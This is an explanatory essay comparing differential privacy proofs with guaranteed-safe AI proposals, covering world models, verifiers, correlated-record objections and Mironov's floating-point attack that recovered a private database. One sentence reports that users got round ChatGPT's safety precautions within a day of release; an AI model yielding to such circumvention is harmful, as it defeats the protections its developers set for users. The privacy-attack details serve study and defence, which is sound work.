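# Limits of the differential privacy analogy for guaranteed-safe AI

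## What does each kind of guarantee promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of a randomised computation. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any given output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) reports that the US Census Bureau has used DP to publish commuting patterns, Google to gather statistics from the Chrome browser, and Apple to model how people use emoji.

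Guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) is younger than differential privacy and still mostly a research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of proposals to give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, where developers today rely on tests. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" among the research areas worth pursuing.

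Privacy was once about as vague a social good as safety is now. A few theorists defined it, others built algorithms that provably meet the definition, and companies and governments used them. Whether this is a precedent for proving AI systems safe depends on what the two kinds of guarantee have in common.

The two kinds of guarantee do share a motive. Before DP, data holders mostly relied on removing names, but attackers kept re-identifying people by matching the records against other data. Testing a system against attacks in advance does not settle whether it is safe either. In membership inference, a common attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a given person's data was used to train a model. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that the failure of such an attack does not show that the system is safe, because a stronger one might succeed.

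Dalrymple and colleagues make the same complaint about red-teaming, the practice of hiring people to provoke bad behaviour from an AI system before release. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Researchers in both fields hope for a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the testers were.

### Differential privacy

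An earlier definition that failed helps explain this one. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to published results should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without those results. In *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, a set of lectures at Columbia University, Geambasu explains why no useful statistic can meet that standard. If a study finds that smoking is associated with lung cancer, anyone who knows that a certain man smokes learns something new about his health, even if he never took part in the study.

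DP requires only that the published results look nearly the same whether or not the man's record is in the dataset.

To make this exact, call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one unit of data, here one person's record. Call the randomised computation that takes in a dataset and releases an output a mechanism, M. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

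Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from the mechanism's own random choices. Since x and x′ can swap places in the inequality, neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution for any two neighbouring datasets. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, so the distribution is the same for all datasets, and the output is useless because it reveals nothing about the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. Geambasu translates this for a customer reading a company's terms and conditions as a promise that agreeing to the use of their data raises their privacy risk by no more than 11%. This increase is relative, so a 2% chance that somebody learns the customer's secret becomes at most about 2.2%.

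Many practical mechanisms meet only a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, the ε guarantee holds except with probability δ. This probability needs to be very small, because with n people in the dataset and δ = 1/n, a mechanism could pick one person at random, publish their entire record, and still satisfy the definition. Geambasu's rule of thumb is δ = 1/n², or one in a hundred million for ten thousand patients.

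How small ε should be is a matter of policy, and practice varies widely. Geambasu suggests 0.1 for simple statistics but says that machine learning tends to need 1 or even 10. At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too weak to ensure that risks hardly change.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition. An interviewer asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again, and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so the procedure is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

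The factor of 3 limits how much the interviewer can learn about the person answering. If the interviewer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance this person had cheated, a "yes" raises that to 25%, because the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9. One answer can never raise the odds further, and anyone who said "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin.

The interviewer still gets a usable survey because the noise that hides each person's true answer mostly cancels in the total. If a fraction p of the population has cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a 40% "yes" rate implies that about 30% have cheated. With ten thousand respondents, the standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point.

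In randomised response, people protect their own data before anyone collects it. More often, a trusted body already holds the records. For example, a hospital might want to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1, so the query's sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer, is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric, peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, or width, is the sensitivity divided by ε.

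The proof uses b for the scale, so b = 1/ε. Suppose the true count is 1,000 with a particular patient and 999 without her. The probability density of releasing some number y is proportional to exp(−|y − 1000|/b) with her and exp(−|y − 999|/b) without her. The distances from y to 1,000 and 999 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most exp(1/b) = e^ε. The same argument covers any two neighbouring datasets, whatever the diagnosis.

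At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, so the published figure is within about 7 of the truth half the time and within about 30 of it 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it ruins the statistic for a small clinic with eight such patients. Geambasu stresses that the size of the noise depends on ε and the sensitivity of the query, not on the size of the database, so large institutions lose less relative accuracy than small ones for the same privacy.

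DP is a relative guarantee. It bounds how much worse things can get than in a stated comparison case, but not how bad that comparison case may be. If insurers raise the smoker's premium because of what the study finds about smokers, he pays more, just as he would have if he had stayed out of it. The inequality also allows a small effect, of size ε, each time the hospital answers a question, and these effects add up. A popular version of the promise overstates this protection. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) quotes Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, who wrote the standard textbook, as telling participants that the use of their data will not affect them, "adversely or otherwise".

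### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues build their guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Guaranteed-safe AI includes a world model because people care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a self-driving car always issues a command to brake when it receives a certain camera image. The car could still hit someone, depending on the road surface and what the person in front of it does next.

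In their Definition 3.1, a system counts as guaranteed safe if its guarantee comes from these three components and satisfies three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.
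3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively. In other words, it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for more.

The second criterion is mathematical, and in the best case a computer can check it line by line. The third is a claim about the world, and a verifier that works inside a world model cannot show that the model has left nothing out. The third criterion also includes the qualifier "where feasible" because engineers will not always be able to build a model that errs on the safe side.

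An appendix to the paper states this in symbols. The AI system is a policy π, which maps its history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can justify assigning it a particular probability. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if this number falls in a permissible range.

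One of the paper's worked cases is an autonomous car. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of driving rules ranked by precedence. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, including models of the car's other components, the vehicles, people and objects around it, the weather, the time of day, and what the humans involved want. Experts would write some of these models, and a learning algorithm would fit others to data. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer core rules and weaker assumptions. According to the paper, the backup is needed because switching off the controller doesn't make a moving car safe.

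Suppose this car is approaching a zebra crossing with someone standing at the kerb. Nobody has an accurate model of what that person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what the person will do. The set might include every path a person could take at up to a certain running speed. The verifier must then show that the car satisfies the rulebook for each behaviour in the set. A wider set makes the model easier to trust but the proof harder to find, and if the set is wide enough, the only provably safe policy may be to drive very slowly.

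World models can be much better or worse than this, and the paper ranks approaches to building them by how much safety each would bring if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which researchers can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
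- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics. Such a model may drop detail but may not drop any possibility.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

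A single system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine Level 5 rigour for a system's sensors but say nobody will achieve it for social phenomena. Engineers have written adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. For systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will often have to learn the model. They place most methods for doing so around Level 2 or 3, or possibly Level 4 if the learned model passes further checks. The car at the crossing needs both kinds of model. Its proof may rest on excellent physics for the brakes and a rough guess about the pedestrian, with most of the danger coming from the guess.

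"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and specifications on a similar one. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and Levels 1 to 3 are tests of increasing discipline. At Levels 4 and 5, an automated tool searches for inputs that make the system fail. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they could run forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the tool stops after a finite time. Level 9 produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 does so with a proof short enough for a human to read. The paper calls for Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At every level, the result is relative to the world model, so even a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator.

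Proponents of GSAI differ a lot in how much they expect from it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants the laws of physics to make harm impossible, even for a superintelligent adversary. The 2024 paper proposes only bounds on probabilities, and suggests modest early targets such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* is narrower still, presenting cars as a near-term use without arguing that the approach solves AI safety in general. Dalrymple until recently ran Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he announced his departure in April 2026 and now pursues a different approach to alignment.

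### How far anyone has drawn the comparison

The main text of the GSAI paper draws its examples from older branches of engineering, including aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and, most prominently, bridges. It does not mention DP. The paper reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

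The closest thing to the analogy comes from privacy researchers. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), Kearns and Roth call DP a success story in a wider effort to write social values into algorithms as exact definitions. They hope that fairness research will repeat this success, and they expect that to take decades. They also list AI safety, along with transparency, explainability and accountability, among the important topics that nobody has yet formalised convincingly. Their letter came out four years before the GSAI paper, so they had no such proposal to judge.

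*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) places privacy and safety in the same formal framework. Wing, a Columbia computer scientist who later co-authored the GSAI paper, starts from the standard form of a verification problem, E, M ⊨ P, which means that system M satisfies property P in environment E. For a self-driving car, M is the car, E is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings, and P might be safety. When the system is a machine-learned model by itself, P can stand for safety, robustness, privacy or fairness, and Wing gives DP as an example of a property that involves probabilities. She does not argue that success with privacy makes success with safety likely, and she warns that some desirable properties may be impossible to formalise.

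The most recent version is in Szyller's lectures from spring 2026, *Pinky Promise or Ironclad* (Szyller, 2026), which set out a spectrum of guarantees for machine learning. Empirical guarantees, based on testing, are at the weak end. DP provides statistical guarantees and sits in the middle. Cryptography is near the formal end, just short of doing nothing, the only perfectly safe option. Szyller wants the whole field to move towards the formal end, with guarantees that people can compose, quantify, verify and audit. He treats DP and cryptography as gold standards, but the properties he hopes to bring up to that standard are ones such as robustness to manipulated inputs, fairness, and proof of where a model came from. Guaranteeing that a system will keep humans safe from its own actions in the open world is much more demanding.

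Some research connects DP and AI without drawing the analogy to GSAI. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) surveys ways to use DP as a tool inside AI systems, to improve security, stabilise learning or build fairer models. It does not compare the two kinds of guarantee to examine whether GSAI can learn from DP's example.

### Three places where a proof can miss

A correct proof can still fail to protect anyone, and this can happen in different ways. The hospital and the car are both vulnerable to all of them, but to different degrees.

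An implementation gap is a difference between the algorithm a proof covers and the program that runs. The Laplace proof assumes noise drawn from a continuous range of real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Attackers have been able to break the guarantee by exploiting this difference alone. In the car, the proof may cover a control algorithm, while compiled code on a physical chip applies the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Szyller says that the theory of randomised response is sound and there are "only" implementation bugs to worry about. The quotation marks are his, and they are justified because even cryptography, with its published mathematics, needs extensive validation programmes and audits.

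A modelling gap is a difference between a proof's description of the world and the world itself. The hospital has a small one. Its proof assumes that removing a patient changes the count by at most 1. If the database counts admissions rather than patients, and one patient was admitted three times, removing her changes the count by 3 and the true factor is e^(3ε). The hospital can find and fix this by checking its own records.

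For the car, these facts are about strangers. A child on an electric scooter may reach the crossing faster than any pedestrian in the world model. People also react to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. They raise this as an objection to safety claims based on accident-free miles, but it applies equally to a world model fitted to traffic from before the cars arrived.

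A specification gap is a difference between the property that somebody proved and the property that people wanted. The study's privacy guarantee held exactly for the smoker with the higher premium, but he may still feel that the study exposed him. Kearns and Roth accept this gap as a consequence of precision, since no single formal definition could cover everything people mean by privacy. A rule against ever touching a pedestrian also leaves a gap, because a car can obey it while stopping in front of an ambulance and staying there. The rulebook's ranking of rules is an attempt to catch such cases, and it works for the conflicts that its writers anticipated.

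## Why does a differential privacy proof need no model of the world?

The hospital's modelling gap is small because the proof behind its published count relies on almost no assumptions about the world outside its own records. The hospital doesn't have to estimate how common the disease is, who might attack the data or what an attacker already knows. Earlier researchers wanted a stronger kind of privacy that would have depended on such facts, and DP became provable when its inventors settled for a weaker guarantee.

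### The goal that nobody could meet

Cryptographers had much the same goal for secret messages as Dalenius had for published results. Five years after him, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, under which an encrypted message teaches an eavesdropper nothing about its contents. Encryption can achieve this, but Dwork's *Differential Privacy* showed in 2006 that a useful database cannot achieve the equivalent.

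In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a sensitive secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the published average to work out her exact height. The attacker could not have done this without the database, so the publication fails Dalenius's test, even if Gross's own record is not in the data.

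The tip may look too contrived to matter, or like something that a little noise in the averages would fix. Dwork's general theorem, which she proved with Moni Naor, shows that some such tip exists for any useful database that meets certain technical conditions, with or without noise. The construction goes roughly as follows:

1. A useful database lets its users learn the answers to some list of questions that they could not have predicted. Call these answers w.
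2. Someone who knows the data picks a secret about a person. From w they compute a string of random-looking bits, r, as long as the secret.
3. They combine the secret with r bit by bit, as spies do with a one-time pad, and hand the scrambled result to the attacker as a tip.
4. Without the database, the tip is practically indistinguishable from random bits. With the database, the attacker learns w, recomputes r and unscrambles the secret.

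If the database adds noise, the attacker sees only an approximation of w. Dwork handles this with a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that recovers the same r from any list of answers close enough to the original. The attack therefore works as long as the published answers are roughly right, which they must be to be useful.

Encryption avoids the problem because only the recipient has the key, so a message can be informative to the recipient and meaningless to an eavesdropper. Published statistics have no key, so the medical researcher and the attacker, who may be the same person, read the same table.

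Anyone who wanted to keep Dalenius's goal would have to assume limits on what attackers know. The hospital could list the kinds of tips attackers might have and prove that its figures are harmless when combined with them. That list would be a world model, and the proof wouldn't cover a tip the hospital hadn't thought of.

Dwork instead replaced the absolute guarantee with a relative one, under which any given disclosure is almost equally likely whether or not a person's record is in the data. Gross's secret may still be disclosed, but in Dwork's words "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

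Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) adopt the same standard in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, their guide to the confidentiality of the 2020 US census. They count an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's data caused it. Otherwise, they point out, a study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972 would breach the privacy of smokers born after it finished.

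### What the guarantee means for an attacker's beliefs

An example in the census guide shows how privacy can depend on what an attacker already knows. Suppose a statistical office publishes the exact number of 52-year-old women in some group. The count is 523 with a woman called Jessie and would be 522 without her. The published number reveals Jessie's age to someone who has already counted the other 522, but reveals next to nothing to a stranger. Kifer and colleagues suggest that experts would disagree about what knowledge to assume, a choice that DP avoids.

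If the office adds random noise, it no longer has to choose among these suggestions. Either dataset could now have produced the number 523, and the office only has to limit how much more likely one dataset was to produce it than the other.

Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what anyone can learn. Let x and x′ be neighbouring datasets, for instance with and without Jessie's record, and let o be the published output. For an attacker with any prior beliefs that don't rule out either dataset,

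Pr[x | o] / Pr[x′ | o] = (Pr[M(x) = o] / Pr[M(x′) = o]) · (Pr[x] / Pr[x′]).

The last factor is the attacker's prior odds, which the office cannot know and doesn't need to. The factor before it depends only on the mechanism, and the definition of DP keeps it between e^−ε and e^ε. So whatever the attacker believed beforehand, the output multiplies the odds between the two datasets by at most e^ε.

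Take ε = ln 3, the value for the coin-flipping survey. Suppose that an attacker already knows every other record and gives a 1% chance that Jessie's record is in the dataset too. The odds are 1 to 99. The output can raise them to 3 to 99 at most, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, write this as a formula. An attacker with prior probability p ends up with a probability of at most

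p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

Some critics dislike guarantees about ratios because people may not care if a tiny risk triples; they worry about large absolute increases. Kazan and colleagues show that DP also limits the absolute change in any attacker's probability to (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = ln 3 the limit is 27 percentage points, and the worst case is an attacker who goes from 37% to 63%. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 2.5 points.

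The looser (ε, δ) version gives a weaker guarantee. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, employees answer a survey about their manager, who then sees a noisy summary. The manager starts out 50% sure that a certain employee complained. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the summary leaves the manager between 48% and 52% sure. With δ at one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues prove only that this range holds with at least 99% probability. This bound allows a failure probability much larger than δ because (ε, δ)-DP is not equivalent to ε-DP that fails with probability δ.

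These calculations involve an attacker who knows every record but one. Real attackers are usually unsure about many records, and they may have any kind of outside information. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) covers all of these attackers. It compares what an attacker concludes from an output with what the same attacker would have concluded from the same output if someone had replaced Jessie's record with a default value before the computation. It proves that the two conclusions are close for every possible set of prior beliefs. For example, an attacker with the tip about Terry Gross works out her height whether or not her record is replaced, so her record made almost no difference.

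The proof works because DP limits the ratio of two probabilities. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a variant that limits their difference instead. The variant would have to allow a difference of around 1/n for a dataset of n people to permit any useful statistics. This would let a mechanism publish one random person's whole record, as a δ of 1/n would.

### Where differential privacy would sit on the world-model scale

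DP comes close to Level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, although they do not place it on the scale themselves. Level 5 has no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Similarly, the DP inequality has to hold for every set of outputs and every pair of neighbouring datasets, including absurd ones in which every patient is 110 years old. Kasiviswanathan and Smith extend this to every attacker, whatever the attacker believes.

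A DP proof needs no world model because DP is a property of how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, the only kind of property that a verifier can check without one. Such properties are not enough for the car, but the inventors of DP found one that people value in its own right. No single run of the program can satisfy or violate DP, because it compares the program's behaviour on two different inputs. Computer scientists call such a property a hyperproperty, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention hyperproperties among the things that a safety specification may contain.

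Most of the proposals for open settings that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss fall between Levels 2 and 4. One is to have language models write programs that simulate the relevant part of the world. Another is to train neural networks to assign probabilities to many candidate theories in proportion to the evidence.

The most ambitious approach, at Level 4, derives models from the laws of physics. Even this would leave gaps that only observation can fill. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

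Demanding Level 5 for the car would not help. In some possible world a pedestrian leaps in front of it too late for it to brake, so no moving car can satisfy in every possible world a rule against hitting people. Dalenius's goal failed in a similar way, because it was an absolute promise about an outcome that something outside the database could always prevent.

DP's claim to Level 5 has limits. The theorem covers only the path from a record through the mechanism to the published output. If a nurse tells someone about the patient, or the program's response time depends on her record, information reaches the attacker by another path. Someone also has to decide what counts as one person's data.

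### The objection from correlated records

In "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala challenged the idea that differential privacy needs no assumptions about the world. They argued that nobody can publish useful results and protect people against inference without assuming something about how the data are generated. The problem is worst when people's records are correlated.

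In a household of ten people, a disease might be so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. If a hospital uses the Laplace mechanism at ε = ln 3 to report how many people at that address are ill, the noise has a scale of only about 0.9. The true answer is either 0 or 10, so the noise can hardly hide which it is.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular woman in the house is ill, and the published number is 10 or more. A number that high has a probability of one half if the household is ill, and is 3^10 = 59,049 times less likely if everyone is healthy. The attacker's odds that she is ill rise from 1:99 to about 596:1, a probability of 99.8%. In the earlier calculation with the same ε, a 1% suspicion could rise to at most 2.9%.

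The earlier bound still holds, but it was about two neighbouring datasets, and the attacker's question is now whether the woman is ill. To answer it, Bayes' rule has to average over everything that the other records might contain. If r stands for the records of everyone else,

Pr[o | she is ill] = Σ_r Pr[r | she is ill] · Pr[M(r, ill) = o],

and likewise if she is healthy. For each r, DP keeps Pr[M(r, ill) = o] within a factor of e^ε of Pr[M(r, healthy) = o]. It has no influence on the weights, Pr[r | she is ill] and Pr[r | she is healthy]. If her health is independent of everyone else's, the weights are the same in both sums and the whole ratio stays within e^ε. In the shared house they are completely different, because her being ill means that nine other people are ill. The attacker is really comparing datasets that differ in ten records, for which the bound is e^(10ε).

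A simple limit on what attackers can infer therefore needs an extra assumption. One can assume either that the records are independent, which Kazan and colleagues note is unreasonable for a contagious disease, or that the attacker already knows every record except the target's. The literature calls such an attacker a "strong adversary", but despite the name, a proof against one doesn't always cover attackers who know less. In the household, someone who already knows that the other nine are ill also knows about the woman and learns nothing from the count, but a stranger learns almost everything.

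Several papers have concluded that DP implicitly relies on one of these assumptions. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reply that this conclusion comes from confusing association with causation. DP limits how much a record affects the output, but not how strongly the two are associated.

Their example is a survey about a genetic disease, in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. If a scientist could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, his genes might change too. Two records would then differ, and the probability of an output could shift by a factor of up to e^(2ε). If the scientist changed only Ada's record, Byron's would stay the same and the probability would shift by a factor of at most e^ε. DP guarantees this e^ε limit however closely Ada and Byron are related.

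Tschantz and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal notation, which distinguishes observing that a record D has the value d from setting it to d, written do(D = d). Someone who observes that Ada's record is positive learns something about Byron, but someone who sets it to positive, as a programmer might with a debugger, learns nothing about him, because they chose the value themselves. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when setting any one record to a different value changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, for every distribution the data might come from. The proof does not assume that records are independent, or anything about what attackers know.

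Suppose the woman in the shared house had kept her record out of the hospital's data. The true count would have been 0 or 9, and her housemates' records alone would have made a published number of 10 or more 3^9 = 19,683 times as likely if the household was ill as if it was not. The attacker would have been 99.5% sure that she was ill, instead of 99.8%. Including her record multiplied the odds by 3, the limit the hospital guaranteed.

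Tschantz and colleagues list the mathematical facts in this dispute and report that both sides accept them all. Their reply shows that the DP theorem has no hidden assumption about the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala are still right that a hospital needs to know how a disease spreads before it can tell patients that nobody will find out whether they are ill. Tschantz and colleagues borrow a distinction from Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, between secrets about you and secrets from you. DP protects the woman's own record, which comes from her. Her illness is a secret about her, and nine other people's records also contain it. Kifer and Machanavajjhala themselves co-wrote the 2022 census guide, which defines a privacy breach in causal terms.

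A hospital can protect the household by treating all ten people as one unit and adding ten times as much noise, which works for small groups that it knows about. In an epidemic, though, the group might be the whole city, and enough noise to hide the city's infections would make the statistics useless. Dwork wrote that privacy bounds should "disintegrate" as groups get larger, because the purpose of the database is to reveal facts about large groups.

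The hospital's other option is to adopt a world model, as privacy researchers must when they want a guarantee about what attackers will find out. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later developed Pufferfish, a framework in which the publisher states which secrets to protect and which beliefs about the data attackers might hold, then proves a limit on what those attackers can infer about the secrets. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) shows how to turn ordinary DP mechanisms into Pufferfish mechanisms for any given prior over the data. If the disease spreads in a way that the stated beliefs do not allow for, the proof no longer covers the patients. The car at the zebra crossing is in much the same position.

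### Attackers with unlimited computing power

A DP proof also makes no assumption about how much computing power an attacker has. Suppose an attacker runs a program on the published output to decide whether Jessie is in the data. The outputs for which the program returns "yes" form a set S. The definition limits how much Jessie's record can change the probability of any set of outputs, so the limit applies to S however long the program takes to run.

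Most cryptography offers a weaker guarantee than this. It is secure only if certain mathematical problems take impossibly long to solve, and nobody has proved that they do. Cryptographers trust these problems because many capable people have failed to solve them quickly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had found flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and had always been there.

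The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency had warned of a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Such surprises can also happen with the newer methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

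In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic write that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Proponents of DP and GSAI hope to do without this kind of evidence. No new algorithm could weaken the inequality behind the Laplace mechanism. Someone who copies a hospital's encrypted files today may be able to read them in twenty years if somebody breaks the cipher by then. But a correctly randomised count that the hospital publishes today will reveal no more about a patient's record in twenty years than it does now, although later releases about the same patients may reveal more.

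Actual DP software gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The Laplace proof requires truly random noise, but computers usually produce pseudorandom numbers by stretching a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed, subtract the resulting noise from a large set of published tables, and see which seed leaves figures that are consistent with each other.

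The program is therefore private only against attackers with limited computing power, and only if its generator is hard to predict. Ciphers depend on the same kind of assumption, and many generators are built from ciphers such as AES. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms they found weaknesses in, so there is no public evidence that their discovery affects DP software. A hospital could avoid the assumption by drawing all its noise from a physical source of randomness, but its guarantee would then rely on the hardware working as its makers describe.

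## What went wrong when software proven private leaked data?

Attackers can break differentially private software with an ordinary computer. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) found the same flaw in all four general-purpose differentially private systems available to the public. Each added Laplace noise by the textbook method, and an attacker could often infer the true answers from the last digits of the noisy ones.

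### How the last digits gave the answer away

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with about 16 significant digits. The numbers a computer can represent this way have gaps between them, which are narrower near zero.

The usual way to draw Laplace noise of scale b is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1, calculate b · ln U and choose a plus or minus sign at random. In the theorem, U can be any real number in that range, so any amount of noise is possible. On a computer, U typically comes from an evenly spaced grid, such as the multiples of 2^−53. The logarithm stretches parts of this grid and squeezes others, so after rounding, some amounts of noise can come from several values of U and others can't occur at all.

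An invented computer with a very coarse grid makes the problem visible. It picks U from eight values and rounds the noise to one decimal place. For b = 1, which means ε = 1 for a count, it can produce only these amounts of noise, with either sign:

| Value of U | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

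The hospital's true count is 1,000 with a certain patient and 999 without her. Suppose the hospital publishes 1,000.4. The noise must be 0.4 if she is in the data and 1.4 if she is not. This computer can produce 1.4 but not 0.4, so she is not in the data. With true Laplace noise, a figure around 1,000.4 would have been weak evidence that she was in the data, since it would be about 2.7 times as likely with her record as without it.

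Each true count can lead to 15 different published figures, but only five of them can come from both counts. The hospital would reveal the true count 62.5% of the time.

The holes in real floating-point noise are far too small to affect statistics, but an attacker who looks at every digit can exploit them. With ε = 1/3, Mironov found two neighbouring floating-point numbers just above 1.5, one of which could only come from a true answer of 0 and the other only from a true answer of 1. He compares this to a system whose noise is always an even number. However much noise that system adds, anyone can tell a count of 999 from a count of 1,000 by checking whether the published figure is odd.

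Adding more noise therefore doesn't help. At ε = 10^−6, a single answer should reveal practically nothing, but it ruled out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this against PINQ, one of the four systems. He asked how many records began with each possible character, used the last digits of the answers to eliminate wrong counts, and then repeated the process with one more character added to each beginning that occurred. He recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below 10^−6.

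### Failed and successful repairs to the noise

Mironov showed that two simple repairs fail. The first is to round the noise to a coarser grid before adding it. This is safe for whole-number counts, but for some queries, two possible true answers can differ by less than one grid step. Their sets of possible outputs then don't overlap, so a single output reveals which answer is the true one.

The other fix is to fill the holes, so that the noise can take any value the computer can represent. This fails because the computer also rounds when it adds. If the true answer is 0, the output is the noise itself, with all its fine digits. If the true answer is 1, the sum is larger and the computer rounds away the finest digits, so an output that still has them cannot have come from a true answer of 1.

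His own repair, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise first and then rounds the result to a coarse grid, with steps about as wide as the noise. It also cuts off results beyond a fixed limit B. The possible outputs no longer depend on the true answer. Mironov proved that for a query with sensitivity 1 the program satisfies DP with

ε = (1 + 2^−49 · B) / b,

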